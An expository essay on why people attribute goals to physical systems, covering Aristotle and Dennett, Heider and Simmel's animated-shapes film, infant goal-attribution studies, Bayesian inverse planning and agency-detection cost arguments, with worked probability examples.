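# Why people attribute goals to physical processes, and whether a formal definition of a goal can rest on that habit

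## Two ways to explain what a thing does

People explain events in two main ways, by their physical causes and by the goals they served. Explaining by goals comes so easily that people extend it from humans and animals to thermostats, rivers and shapes moving on a screen. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over what such explanations mean. More recently, psychologists have studied when people give them, and computer scientists have tried to define a goal precisely enough to use in calculations.

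A mouse sees a cat waiting at a hole on its left and a piece of cheese at a hole on its right, and it runs to the right. A physiologist could explain this by the light that reached the mouse's eyes, the nerve cells that fired in response and the muscles that contracted as a result. Almost anyone else would say that the mouse wanted the cheese and wanted to keep away from the cat.

Both explanations can be true of the same run, but they support different predictions. Someone who knew enough physiology could predict how fast the leg muscles contract, or what an anaesthetic will do to the mouse. Someone who knows the mouse's goal can predict that it will run left if the cat and the cheese change places, and that it will go round a brick put in its path. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who devised the scene, pointed out in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that people make such predictions without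 knowing anything about maze experiments or the animal's training. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a reason to think physiology would miss something. An animal looks for food in many different ways, set off by many different sights and smells. These are all ways of getting food, but he doubts that a physiological account would reveal anything common to them that other behaviour lacks.

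Explaining the mouse by its wants belongs to *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), which also calls it "commonsense psychology", describes a dispute over what people claim when they use it. On one reading, anyone who says that the mouse wants cheese is claiming that a desire, a state inside the mouse, causes it to run. On the other, the speaker is using a convenient way to predict behaviour and makes no claim about what is inside the mouse. Anyone defining a goal eventually has to take a side, because on the first reading behaviour is only evidence of a goal, and examining the mouse's brain could show that the observer was wrong.

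### Goals and their neighbours

A *goal* is an outcome that an observer sees a system's behaviour as directed towards. People disagree about what else a system needs in order to have one. Three other notions are closely related.

An *intention* is a commitment to a course of action to reach a goal. A person who intends to buy cheese after work has settled on a plan and will arrange other things around it. The mouse can have the cheese as its goal without making such a commitment.

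A *function* is what a thing, or part of it, is for. A typewriter's bell is there to warn the typist that the carriage is near the margin, and a heart is there to pump blood. Neither has to pursue anything to have a function. A heart that has stopped still has its function, which is why a doctor can say it has failed.

A *tendency* is only a regular result. Hot tea cools and loose stones end up at the bottom of the hill, but neither process needs a purpose. Tendencies cause much of the difficulty in defining a goal. Every system with a goal also has a tendency to reach it, so a definition based only on regular results will count cooling tea as having a goal too.

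Goals also share with beliefs a property that philosophers call *intentionality*. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define it as aboutness: a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. This technical term has no special link with intending to do something. Dennett's 1971 paper gave a working test based on language, in which a sentence is intentional if swapping two names for the same thing can turn it from true to false. Sentences about goals meet this test, but sentences about collisions do not. Suppose the cheese is the poisoned bait. If a stone hits the cheese, it hits the poisoned bait, but if a mouse wants the cheese, it does not follow that the mouse wants the poisoned bait.

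### Explaining by what comes later

Aristotle gave the oldest systematic treatment of the two kinds of explanation. He held that "why?" has four kinds of answer, traditionally known as the four causes: what a thing is made of, what it is, where the change came from (the *efficient cause*), and what it is for (the *final cause*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates the last two with a bronze statue. The efficient cause is the art of bronze-casting, as the sculptor exercises it. The final cause is the statue, and one cannot explain why anybody made the mould or melted the metal without mentioning it. A *teleological explanation* explains something by the end it serves or the outcome it leads to.

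A teleological explanation need not mention a mind. Aristotle chose the art over the artisan as the efficient cause partly because he wanted a model that would also apply to nature, where he saw no beliefs or desires at work. He also saw that not everything with a useful result has a final cause. In an objection he gave to an imagined opponent, rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water. The corn may grow as a result, or the harvest may rot, but the rain does not fall for the sake of either. The opponent asks why teeth should be any different. Perhaps the front ones come up sharp and the back ones broad through material processes alone, and it is a coincidence that this suits the animal. Aristotle replied that coincidence cannot explain why teeth regularly grow in the arrangement the animal needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply does not prove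 that nature has final causes, but argues that they explain the regularity best. Natural selection has since provided another explanation, which is that animals with badly arranged teeth leave fewer descendants.

The mouse eats the cheese after it runs, so explaining the running by the eating seems to make a later event cause an earlier one. McGregor and Chrisley (2020) resolve this puzzle with a thought experiment in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*. A scientist who has no folk psychology, and can think only about physical objects, studies a ball that rolls down a rugged slope and drops through one of two chutes 10 cm apart. An unfamiliar blob lies on the floor in front of the slope. From many trials, she knows that the ball always comes out within five seconds, that in over 90 per cent of trials the blob is by then directly beneath the chute the ball comes out of, and that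 the blob never exceeds a certain speed.

She now starts a new trial, with settings that she knows will send the ball through the left-hand chute, and wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds. She knows nothing about its insides, but she expects it to be under the left-hand chute at five seconds, and its top speed limits how far it can travel in the last two. McGregor and Chrisley give the top speed only as a symbol. If it is 2 cm per second, the blob must already be within 4 cm of the chute after three seconds. A line on the floor midway between the chutes is 5 cm from each, so the blob will be to the left of it.

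She reasons from a later state to an earlier one, much as a mathematician can work out a curve from its two end points, but the later state does not cause the earlier one. She bases her expectation about the fifth second on past trials, and whatever moves the blob acts on it at the time. McGregor and Chrisley call this way of reasoning temporal interpolation and compare it to Aristotle's final explanation. Reasoning forward from the mechanism resembles his efficient explanation.

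Suppose somebody removes the cheese while the mouse is running towards it, and the mouse doesn't see this happen. "It wanted the cheese" still explains the run, but eating the cheese cannot have caused the run, because the mouse never eats it. Cases like this require a counterpart of belief as well as of goal. McGregor and Chrisley set out to recover the principle that one should expect an agent to behave in ways that would bring about its goals if its beliefs were true.

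### Dennett's three stances

Aristotle classified explanations by the kind of answer they give, while Dennett classifies predictions by what the person making them relies on. Most later attempts to define a goal in terms of prediction start from Dennett's classification. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies, or stances.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. People use this method to work out where a falling stone will land, and a cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In principle it works for everything, but for a computer or a mouse it would take far more calculation than anyone can do.

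Taking the *design stance* means ignoring what a system is made of and assuming it will do what somebody built it to do, or what natural selection shaped it to do. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the prediction holds only while the clock works. Predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires going back to physics.

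Taking the *intentional stance* means treating a system as a rational agent. One works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett's earlier paper shows why this is useful with the example of a chess-playing computer. By 1971 the best of these machines were already too complicated for their own designers to predict by following the program. An opponent could still work out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the machine had, and expect the machine to play it. This method can be the only one available to an opponent during a game, but it is risky because it fails when the machine breaks down or plays badly.

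A person can take all three of Dennett's stances towards the same machine. If a chess computer loses power, a repairman looks for a loose wire. A programmer who wants to know how it picks moves reads the code, and an opponent expects it to try for checkmate. Dennett therefore treats the choice of stance as practical, though he also argues that the success of the intentional stance reveals real patterns in behaviour.

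Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use three cases from Dennett's later work to show when the intentional stance is useful: a falling stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, whereas Newton's physics gives the parabola directly. The thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so either description will do. Their game-playing computer is the part of AlphaGo, a program for the board game go, that proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal, to win at go, can be stated in a few words. On this view, the simpler description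 is preferable, and the intentional stance can be appropriate even for a system that only reacts to the current position.

### What would make the notion formal

In everyday speech, people can say well enough whether the stone or the mouse has a goal, but whether the thermostat has one is a matter of taste. A definition of a goal is formal when it gives a rule that takes a description of a system and returns whether its behaviour is directed at an outcome, which outcome, and how strongly. *Goal-directedness* is the property, or the degree of it, that such a rule is meant to capture. Some rules require only a record of what the system did, while others require information about what it would have done in other circumstances, or how it works inside.

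Six simple systems make good test cases for any such rule.

| System | What it does | Goal that someone might attribute to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stone | Falls in an arc to the ground | To reach the ground |
| Ball in a bowl | Settles at the bottom, and rolls back there after a push | To be at the bottom |
| Thermostat | Turns the boiler on below a set temperature and off above it | To keep the room at that temperature |
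| Random walker | Steps left or right at random | None, unless it happens to arrive somewhere interesting |
| Mouse seeking cheese | Runs to the cheese, round obstacles and away from cats | To eat the cheese |
| Chess program | Chooses moves that tend to lead to checkmate | To win |

The ball in a bowl is hard to classify. It compensates for disturbances, as the thermostat does, but it has no sensor or switch, and few people would say that it is trying to do anything. The random walker serves as a control because its steps are noise, so a sound rule should not attribute a strong goal to them.

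Many formal definitions use policies and utility functions. A *policy* gives the probability of each action for each situation or history of observations. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes nearer to the goal or better by its standard. In a simple example, the mouse is in a corridor of squares, with the cheese five squares to its right. The utility function gives 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else, and each step of delay after the first reduces the value of the cheese by a fifth. Going straight there takes five steps, so the cheese is worth 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If the mouse first steps left, the trip takes seven steps and the cheese is worth 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. The best policy is to step right every time. No real mouse is perfect, so the one in this example steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. The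 random walker's policy gives 0.5 to each.

*Bayes' rule* says how to revise one's confidence in a hypothesis when new evidence comes in: multiply the probability that each hypothesis had beforehand by the probability that it gave to the evidence, then divide by the total over all the hypotheses. Suppose that an observer sees something moving in the corridor and thinks it equally likely to be the cheese-seeker or the random walker. It steps right four times in a row. The cheese-seeker would do this with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.656, and the random walker with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. So

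P(cheese-seeker | four steps right) = (0.5 × 0.656) / (0.5 × 0.656 + 0.5 × 0.0625) ≈ 0.91.

If one of the four steps had gone left, the two likelihoods would have been 0.0729 and 0.0625, and the answer would have been about 0.54, only slightly above 0.5.

Reasoning from observed actions back to a goal that would make them sensible is called *inverse planning*. Orseau and colleagues base their measure on the same reasoning. They divide the prior probability equally between a family of agents, described by the utility functions they pursue, and a family of devices, described directly by how inputs lead to outputs. The result depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. If she had included a device with no goal that steps right nine times in ten, it would have fitted every walk in this corridor exactly as well as the cheese-seeker does, and she would have to move the cheese to tell the two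 apart.

Two questions remain. The first is why people attribute goals so readily, and to so many kinds of things. An electrician once explained to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning by saying that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, and the advice was sound. People may be responding to a real difference in how things behave, or they may be projecting goals onto things that have none. The second question is whether this habit can be turned into an exact definition of a goal. If people mostly project, a definition gains little support from agreeing with them.

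## First explanation of the habit: people infer goals from how things move

A mouse running towards cheese goes round a brick in its way and turns if somebody moves the cheese, while a falling stone doesn't adjust its path like this. One explanation of why people attribute goals so readily is that they infer a goal when something heads towards a target, avoids obstacles and changes course when the target moves. This inference is usually right, but a triangle on a screen that moves the same way also seems to be pursuing something, much as a good painting seems to have depth.

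If this explanation is correct, people who watch the same movements should see much the same goals in them, and changing the movements should change the goals they see. When somebody did produce the movements with a goal in mind, people should also identify that goal correctly.

### Heider and Simmel's film

Most research on the subject goes back to a short silent film that Heider and Simmel described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate and photographed them, moving them slightly between exposures. The only other figure is a rectangle, called the "house", with a section that opens like a door.

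The film lasts about two and a half minutes. The large triangle comes out of the house and bumps repeatedly into the small one, which ends up motionless against the wall. Meanwhile the disc goes inside. The large triangle follows, and each time it approaches, the disc moves to another corner. Then the small triangle opens the door and the disc comes out. The two smaller shapes circle the house twice with the large triangle behind them, then leave the screen, and the large triangle breaks the walls.

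Heider and Simmel showed this film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people but in two cases as birds, and 19 told a connected story. The other woman described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but by the end she was calling the large triangle "he".

A second group, of 36 women, was told to treat the shapes as people and then answer ten questions. Thirty-five of them used a word such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear, and half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman. These figures overstate the agreement somewhat, because the questions supplied part of the story. One was "Why did the two triangles fight?", and another included the statement that the large triangle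 had tried to get out of the house. The first group provides better evidence. Nobody had suggested to those women that the shapes were people, yet all but the one who kept to geometry reported a fight, a chase and a large triangle trying to get out.

A third group of 44 saw the film backwards and was also told to treat the shapes as people. All but two did so, but their stories had little in common. One woman saw a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill, and another saw parents arguing over a child. Heider and Simmel suspected that these viewers projected more than the second group had. If viewers had made up their stories regardless of the movements, reversing the film should not have changed how much they agreed. They agreed much less, so the movements in the forward version must have guided their stories. But the reversed film also shows that people can produce a story about goals when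 the movements provide much less evidence for one.

Heider and Simmel then asked which movements produced which impressions. When one shape moves up to another and stops, and the second moves off in the same direction on contact, viewers see the first shape hit the second. When the film is played backwards, they see the second hit the first. But when a shape and the door move together, viewers say that the shape is moving the door whichever way the film runs, because the shapes also move by themselves and the door never does.

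When one shape moves behind another, the back one may be chasing or the front one may be leading. Viewers of the forward film had just seen the large triangle win a fight, and nearly all of them saw it chasing the others. Of the nine viewers of the reversed film who gave a definite answer, four said the smaller shapes were chasing the large triangle and five said it was leading them. Heider and Simmel compare this to watching animals run through high grass, where we see a dog behind a rabbit as chasing it but a small rabbit behind a big one as following it.

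Motives depend on context in the same way. A disc that enters a rectangle could be hiding, looking for something, or being forced in by another shape, and a viewer can't tell which from the movement alone. Of the 14 women in the first group who gave a reason for the disc's entry, 11 said that it was hiding or running for shelter, presumably because the triangles were fighting outside. According to Heider and Simmel, people attribute motives because motives last longer than movements. A passenger on a train sees a constantly changing view, which makes sense only in relation to a landscape that stays where it is. Similarly, a viewer who thinks "it wants to catch the disc" can connect a dozen movements that would otherwise seem to follow one another for no reason.

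Later researchers confirmed the main result, but often with the same film. *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited* (1973) reports that viewers' ratings of the shapes on fixed scales, for qualities such as activity and power, agreed with the original descriptions. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, for which researchers made 32 new films, notes that many in the field were still using the black-and-white original 75 years later. This is a serious limitation because Heider and Simmel composed that film to look like a story, so it can't be used to measure how often movements that look purposeful really have a purpose behind them. They also said they were not studying correctness, and they did not count any of the women's answers as right or wrong.

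*Accurate Judgments of Intention from Motion Cues Alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people can identify a known purpose from movement. Some participants steered shapes on a computer screen with instructions such as to chase, fight or play. Other people then saw only the moving shapes and had to say which purpose each movement had. German adults and Shuar adults, who belong to a hunting and gardening people in the Ecuadorian Amazon, both did much better than chance. The movements evidently carried information about the goals of the people steering, and viewers from two very different cultures could use it. But the viewers chose from a short list of purposes, so they never had to decide whether a movement had a purpose at all.

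### Which movements look like a chase

Stories about jealous lovers are hard to measure, so Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, studied a single goal, chasing. Their displays show several identical discs, most of which move at random. In some displays one disc, the "wolf", pursues another, the "sheep", and the viewer has to find the chase. The viewer's answer can be checked because the program either steers one disc towards another or it doesn't.

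The experimenters varied how directly the wolf pursued the sheep by changing the *chasing subtlety*, the largest angle by which the wolf's heading could differ from a straight line to the sheep. At 0 degrees, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. At 30 degrees, it may head anywhere up to 30 degrees to either side of that line. Viewers found the chase easily when the angle was small, but did much worse as it grew.

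A wolf can stop looking like a chaser while it is still gaining on the sheep. Suppose the sheep stands still and the wolf is equally likely to take any heading within θ radians of the direct line to it. The wolf's average speed towards the sheep is then (sin θ)/θ times its full speed, which is 95 per cent at 30 degrees, 83 per cent at 60 degrees and 64 per cent at 90 degrees. In another task, participants steered the sheep and tried to escape. They had most trouble with moderately subtle wolves, which were hard to pick out but still effective. Wolves that strayed further from the direct line were easier to escape because they pursued so badly. People therefore notice only some pursuit, and Gao, Newman and Scholl distinguish the chasing that people see at once from a "stalking" that they miss.

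The impression also depends on which way a shape faces. Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) showed this in *The Wolfpack Effect* using darts, which have an obvious front and can point in one direction while moving in another. In their displays, many darts move at random, but each keeps turning to point at one moving disc. Together they look like a pack hunting the disc, although none of them is approaching it. Viewers found it harder to detect a real chase when the other darts did this. When participants steered a disc themselves, they avoided the parts of the screen where the darts pointed at it, even though those darts were no more likely to run into it than the rest.

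A defender of the first explanation can account for this false alarm. Animals usually look at what they are hunting, so facing is a good sign of pursuit outside the laboratory, and a visual system that relies on it will make mistakes when an experimenter makes objects face a target without pursuing it. The darts also do respond to the disc, although only by turning. Still, a strong impression of a goal is weaker evidence of pursuit than it feels, even when the impression changes how people act.

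Finding a chase also takes many comparisons. Among five discs there are 20 possible pairs of wolf and sheep, and among ten there are 90, far more than anyone can follow at once. Gao, Baker and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, propose that people find the chase in two stages. A fast search of the whole display picks out movements that look directed at something. Attention then selects a few candidates for a slower inference about what each one intends. With realistic limits on attention and memory, the researchers' model reproduced the pattern of human performance.

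### Infants and the jumping ball

Adults have spent years watching other people, so they might see goals in triangles only because the triangles remind them of human behaviour. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested infants, who have much less of this experience. Infants cannot say what they see, but they look longer at events they do not expect. In a *habituation* study, the experimenters repeat one event until the infant loses interest, then change something and measure how long the infant looks.

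The infants watched a ball jump over an obstacle and come to rest beside another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two test events, one in which the ball made the same jump as before and one in which it went straight to the second ball. If the infants had noticed only the path, the straight line should have surprised them more because it was new, but if they had taken the second ball to be the goal, they should have found the jump more surprising because it was no longer needed to reach the goal. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999), a later study by the same group, extended the result to 9-month-olds but not to 6-month-olds.

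A further group of infants showed that the effect depended on whether the original jump had been necessary, not simply on a liking for watching jumps. For this group, the obstacle had stood behind the moving ball from the start, so the ball had always jumped over empty space. These infants saw the same two test events as the others but did not look longer at the jump.

Gergely and Csibra explain the results by a principle of efficiency, which Csibra sets out in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003). An observer relates what the agent does to the end state that results and to the physical constraints of the situation. The observer treats the end state as a goal if and only if the behaviour is an efficient way of bringing it about under those constraints. Jumping over an obstacle to get to the other side meets this condition, but the same jump is inefficient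 when nothing is in the way.

An observer who knows any two of the goal, the action and the constraints can work out the third. Someone who knows the goal and the constraints can predict the action, as the infants did when the obstacle disappeared. Working out the goal from the action and the constraints is harder, because the observer may never see the agent succeed. Csibra's group tested this with a large ball that followed a small one. When the small ball passed through a narrow gap, the large one had to take a detour, and both then left the screen, so the infants never saw a capture. When the experimenters then widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour than if it went through. Other 12-month-olds saw the small ball stop at the end of the chase, and looked longer if the large ball went past it than if it stopped beside it. Csibra adds that another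 laboratory replicated the finding. Nine-month-olds failed the chase task. They also failed a task that tested the remaining inference, from the action and the goal to the constraints. In that task, 12-month-olds saw a jump and its end point and inferred that a screen hid an obstacle.

Studies with real people are not always so clear. In *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach*, Woodward (1998) repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the other place for the same toy. Researchers often cite this as evidence that infants attribute goals at six months or even earlier. Csibra objects that the infants may only have associated the hand with a particular toy. Understanding the goal means seeing that the hand moved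 *in order to* get the toy, and to test for that, the experimenter must vary whether the movement is needed.

Woodward and Sommerville did so two years later. They put the toys in transparent boxes, and 12-month-olds watched a hand touch one box, open it and take out the toy. After the experimenters swapped the toys, the infants looked longer if the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy. The infants did not look longer at this when the toys had been in front of the boxes from the start, so that opening a box was pointless.

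Infants also take efficiency into account when they copy people. In one experiment, many 14-month-olds who saw an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead later did the same. When the adult was holding a blanket round her shoulders with both hands, only a minority of infants used their heads. They presumably saw that she had used her forehead because her hands were busy, and that their own were free. This goes beyond recognising a goal and comes closer to understanding an intention, meaning a chosen plan.

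Efficiency concerns how an agent gets what it wants, and Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-Month-Old Infants Infer the Value of Goals from the Costs of Actions*, asked whether infants can also judge how much it wants it. A cartoon character jumped a barrier to reach one target but refused a barrier of the same height when the other target was behind it. If agents act only when the value of the goal is greater than the cost of reaching it, then

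value of first target > cost of the jump > value of second target.

The infants then saw the character choose between the two with no barrier in the way, and they looked longer when it chose the second. They might have been responding to some feature of the jumps, such as their height, so the experimenters repeated the test with slopes of different steepness and gaps of different width, and got the same result.

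The looking times allow a more modest interpretation than some of the titles suggest. The 1995 paper credits infants with Dennett's intentional stance, but an infant who expects the ball to take the shortest available route to its end point need not suppose that the ball wants or believes anything. Gergely and Csibra came to agree, and they instead credit the infant with a *teleological stance*, which explains an action only by its outcome and the situation. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate the difference with two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. They argue that children start with the first kind of answer and later develop it into the second. If so, people attribute goals before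 they have any theory of what goes on inside an agent.

### What the helper studies test

Some well-known findings about infants have failed to replicate, most prominently one about helping. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed the puppet up, and another pushed it down. They reported that the infants preferred the helper, and that most reached for it when an experimenter offered them both characters.

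In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, which happened only after the helper had pushed it. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, argued for a simpler explanation, that infants liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that set the bouncing against a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. She found that infants preferred the helper when the climber kept looking towards the top of the hill, and concluded that infants needed to see what the climber was trying to do.

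Others could not reproduce the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, received detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure and used animated videos, but only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment in parallel, then carried out a much larger test, ManyBabies4, using the video version of the hill show rather than live puppets. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 567 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, from 37 laboratories. In the social condition, 49 per cent chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

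These results are strong evidence against the preference as the hill show measures it, but they provide little evidence about whether infants attribute goals. To choose the helper for the reason Hamlin proposed, an infant must see that the climber is trying to reach the top, recognise one push as help, like the character that gave it and then reach for that character. If infants failed at any of these steps, their choices would split evenly. The jumping-ball experiments test only something like the first step, and they measure looking, which is easier for an infant than choosing and grasping.

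The choice of measure may matter. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports a preference for helpers in a study that recorded where infants looked instead of what they reached for. The study also used a story about a ball, which may produce a larger effect than the hill story. Because the measure and the story both changed, the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

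### Inverse planning

The efficiency principle says which actions fit a goal but not how confident an observer should be, or what she should make of an agent that takes a wrong turning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, turned the idea into a calculation that works back from actions to goals by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

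The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and it is used here because the formula leaves out the division by the total over all the goals. To work out how likely the actions would be under each goal, the observer has to assume something about how agents choose.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum assume that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the best action but sometimes don't. For each goal *g*, let Q_g(s, a) be the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, allowing for the cost of the steps that will still remain. Then

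P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions *a′* that the agent could take. The number β measures how reliable the agent is. When β is 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Since longer routes have lower values, the formula contains a graded version of the efficiency principle.

Suppose that an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with goal A at the left-hand end and goal B at the right-hand end. The observer thinks the two goals equally likely, and assumes that each step goes towards the true goal with probability 0.8. A step to the left then has probability 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.2 if it is B, so it multiplies the odds on A by 4. After three steps to the left,

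odds on A = (0.8 / 0.2)³ = 64 to 1,

which is a probability of 64/65, or about 0.98. If the observer had begun by thinking B nine times as likely as A, the odds on A would be 64 to 9, or about 7 to 1.

These odds depend heavily on how reliable she takes the agent to be. If she expected it to step the right way 16 times in 17, each step would multiply the odds by 16, and three steps would make them 4,096 to 1. If she expected it to move at random, she would learn nothing from its steps. If both goals were to the left, beyond a fork in the corridor, she would learn nothing about which one it was heading for until it reached the fork. Where a wall blocks the direct route, a step *away* from A can be evidence for A, because it is the first step of the detour, so a rule that looked only at the agent's heading would get this case wrong.

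An agent may also change its goal. The table below shows an agent that takes three steps towards A and then three towards B. The middle column is based on the assumption that its goal never changes, and the right-hand column on the assumption that it switches to the other goal with probability 0.1 before each step after the first.

| Steps so far | Probability of A if the goal is fixed | Probability that A is the current goal if it can change |
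| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A, A | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| A, A, A | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| A, A, A, B, B | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| A, A, A, B, B, B | 0.50 | 0.10 |

After six steps, an observer who assumes the agent's goal is fixed can't tell what it is, but one who allows for a change is fairly sure, as most people would be, that the agent is now heading for B.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared several versions of the model with human judgements. Participants looked down on a simple layout with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap. They saw an agent move part of the way along a path and rated how likely each goal was. The version with changeable goals predicted the average ratings closely, with a correlation above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match), but a simple rule that used only the agent's latest move did nearly as well. The researchers therefore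 ran a second experiment, in which participants saw more of the path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. This time the simple rule did worse than the changeable-goal version, because it could not use later moves to reinterpret earlier ones. In a third experiment, participants saw several examples and then predicted new actions. Their predictions were best matched by a version in which agents could pass through an intermediate goal on the way to a final one.

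The close fit shows that people's answers resemble those of a noisy-rational calculation, but not that people carry out the calculation. The experimenters had also chosen β and the rate of switching to suit the data, and had supplied the three goals. Outside the laboratory, an observer has to think of the possible goals herself, and some are hard to tell apart. For long stretches, an agent that follows another at a constant distance behaves exactly like one that is trying to catch it but is no faster. The assumption about reliability causes a deeper difficulty, because a bad planner with one goal can behave just like a good planner with another. This later became the basis of formal impossibility results.

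### When people see an agent at all

Inverse planning explains how an observer chooses between goals once she has decided that she is watching an agent. If she considers only hypotheses in which the thing she is watching has a goal, she will find a goal in anything. Suppose she applies the corridor calculation to a falling stone, with the ground as goal A and the sky as goal B. After three steps down, the odds are 64 to 1 that the stone's goal is the ground. The efficiency principle doesn't rule this out, because straight down is the shortest way to the ground. Orseau and colleagues avoid this result by including devices without goals among the hypotheses, but they were designing a measure, and people may not do anything similar.

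One popular explanation is that people attribute goals to things that start moving by themselves. This fits Heider and Simmel's door, which never moved by itself and was not taken for a person by anyone. Csibra and colleagues tested the explanation with infants and rejected it as an account of where goal attribution begins, because the infants attributed goals even without direct evidence that the ball moved under its own power. The researchers concluded that infants start with a principle that they apply to anything whose behaviour fits it, rather than with a list of features that mark out agents. Csibra adds that infants are still more likely to attribute goals to things that move by themselves.

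If infants apply the principle to anything that fits it, they must later learn which things to exclude, such as stones. The fast search for directed movement that Gao and colleagues describe may explain how adults pick out a chase, but it works only on things that move about. It cannot explain why people also say that rain falls so that plants can grow.

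## Second explanation of the habit: people project goals onto things that have none

The second explanation is that people supply the goal themselves, much as they supply the faces they see in clouds. For example, some people say that rain falls so that plants can grow. Raindrops don't steer towards dry fields, and nothing else in their movement suggests a goal, so the idea must come from somewhere else.

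If people project goals onto things that have none, their state of mind should affect how many goals they see, even when what they are looking at stays the same. People who are frightened, lonely or unable to think of another explanation should see more goals than people who are calm, in company and well informed. People should also see agents that are not there more often than they overlook agents that are.

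### When a false alarm is worth its cost

The best-known reason to expect a bias toward seeing agents comes from the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie. A walker in the woods who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses a little time, but the opposite mistake could kill her. Guthrie argued that evolution therefore left people with a low threshold for detecting agents, and that belief in gods is a by-product. *Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2017) treats his 1980 article as the start of the field.

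A short calculation shows how low the threshold could be. Let *p* be the probability that an agent is there, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring a rustle in the bushes has an expected cost of *pM*, and reacting to it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Reacting is cheaper when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a predator does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, running from a rustle does less harm on average whenever the chance of a predator is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Suppose a walker hears 100 rustles, two of which come from predators. Ignoring them all does 200 units of harm, while running every time does 98, because 98 of the runs are false alarms.

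Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, derive a similar rule from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. They ask how strong the evidence must be before an animal treats a long thin object as a snake. With the costs written as above, the animal should do so when

P(evidence | snake) / P(evidence | stick) > [P(stick) / P(snake)] × (*F* / *M*).

In their example there are nine sticks for every snake. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9/50, or 0.18. The animal should then jump away even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like the thing it sees. Seeing such a thing lowers the chance of a snake from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, but jumping is still the better choice. If the two errors do equal harm, the right-hand side is 9, and the animal should ignore anything that does not look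 very much like a snake. The argument therefore supports oversensitivity only where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

False alarms can also be harmful. Andersen asks how a detector could be so sensitive that it finds agents everywhere and still be accurate enough for people to hunt large game together. A hunter who runs from every rustle goes hungry. If the harm from a false alarm is 20 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent.

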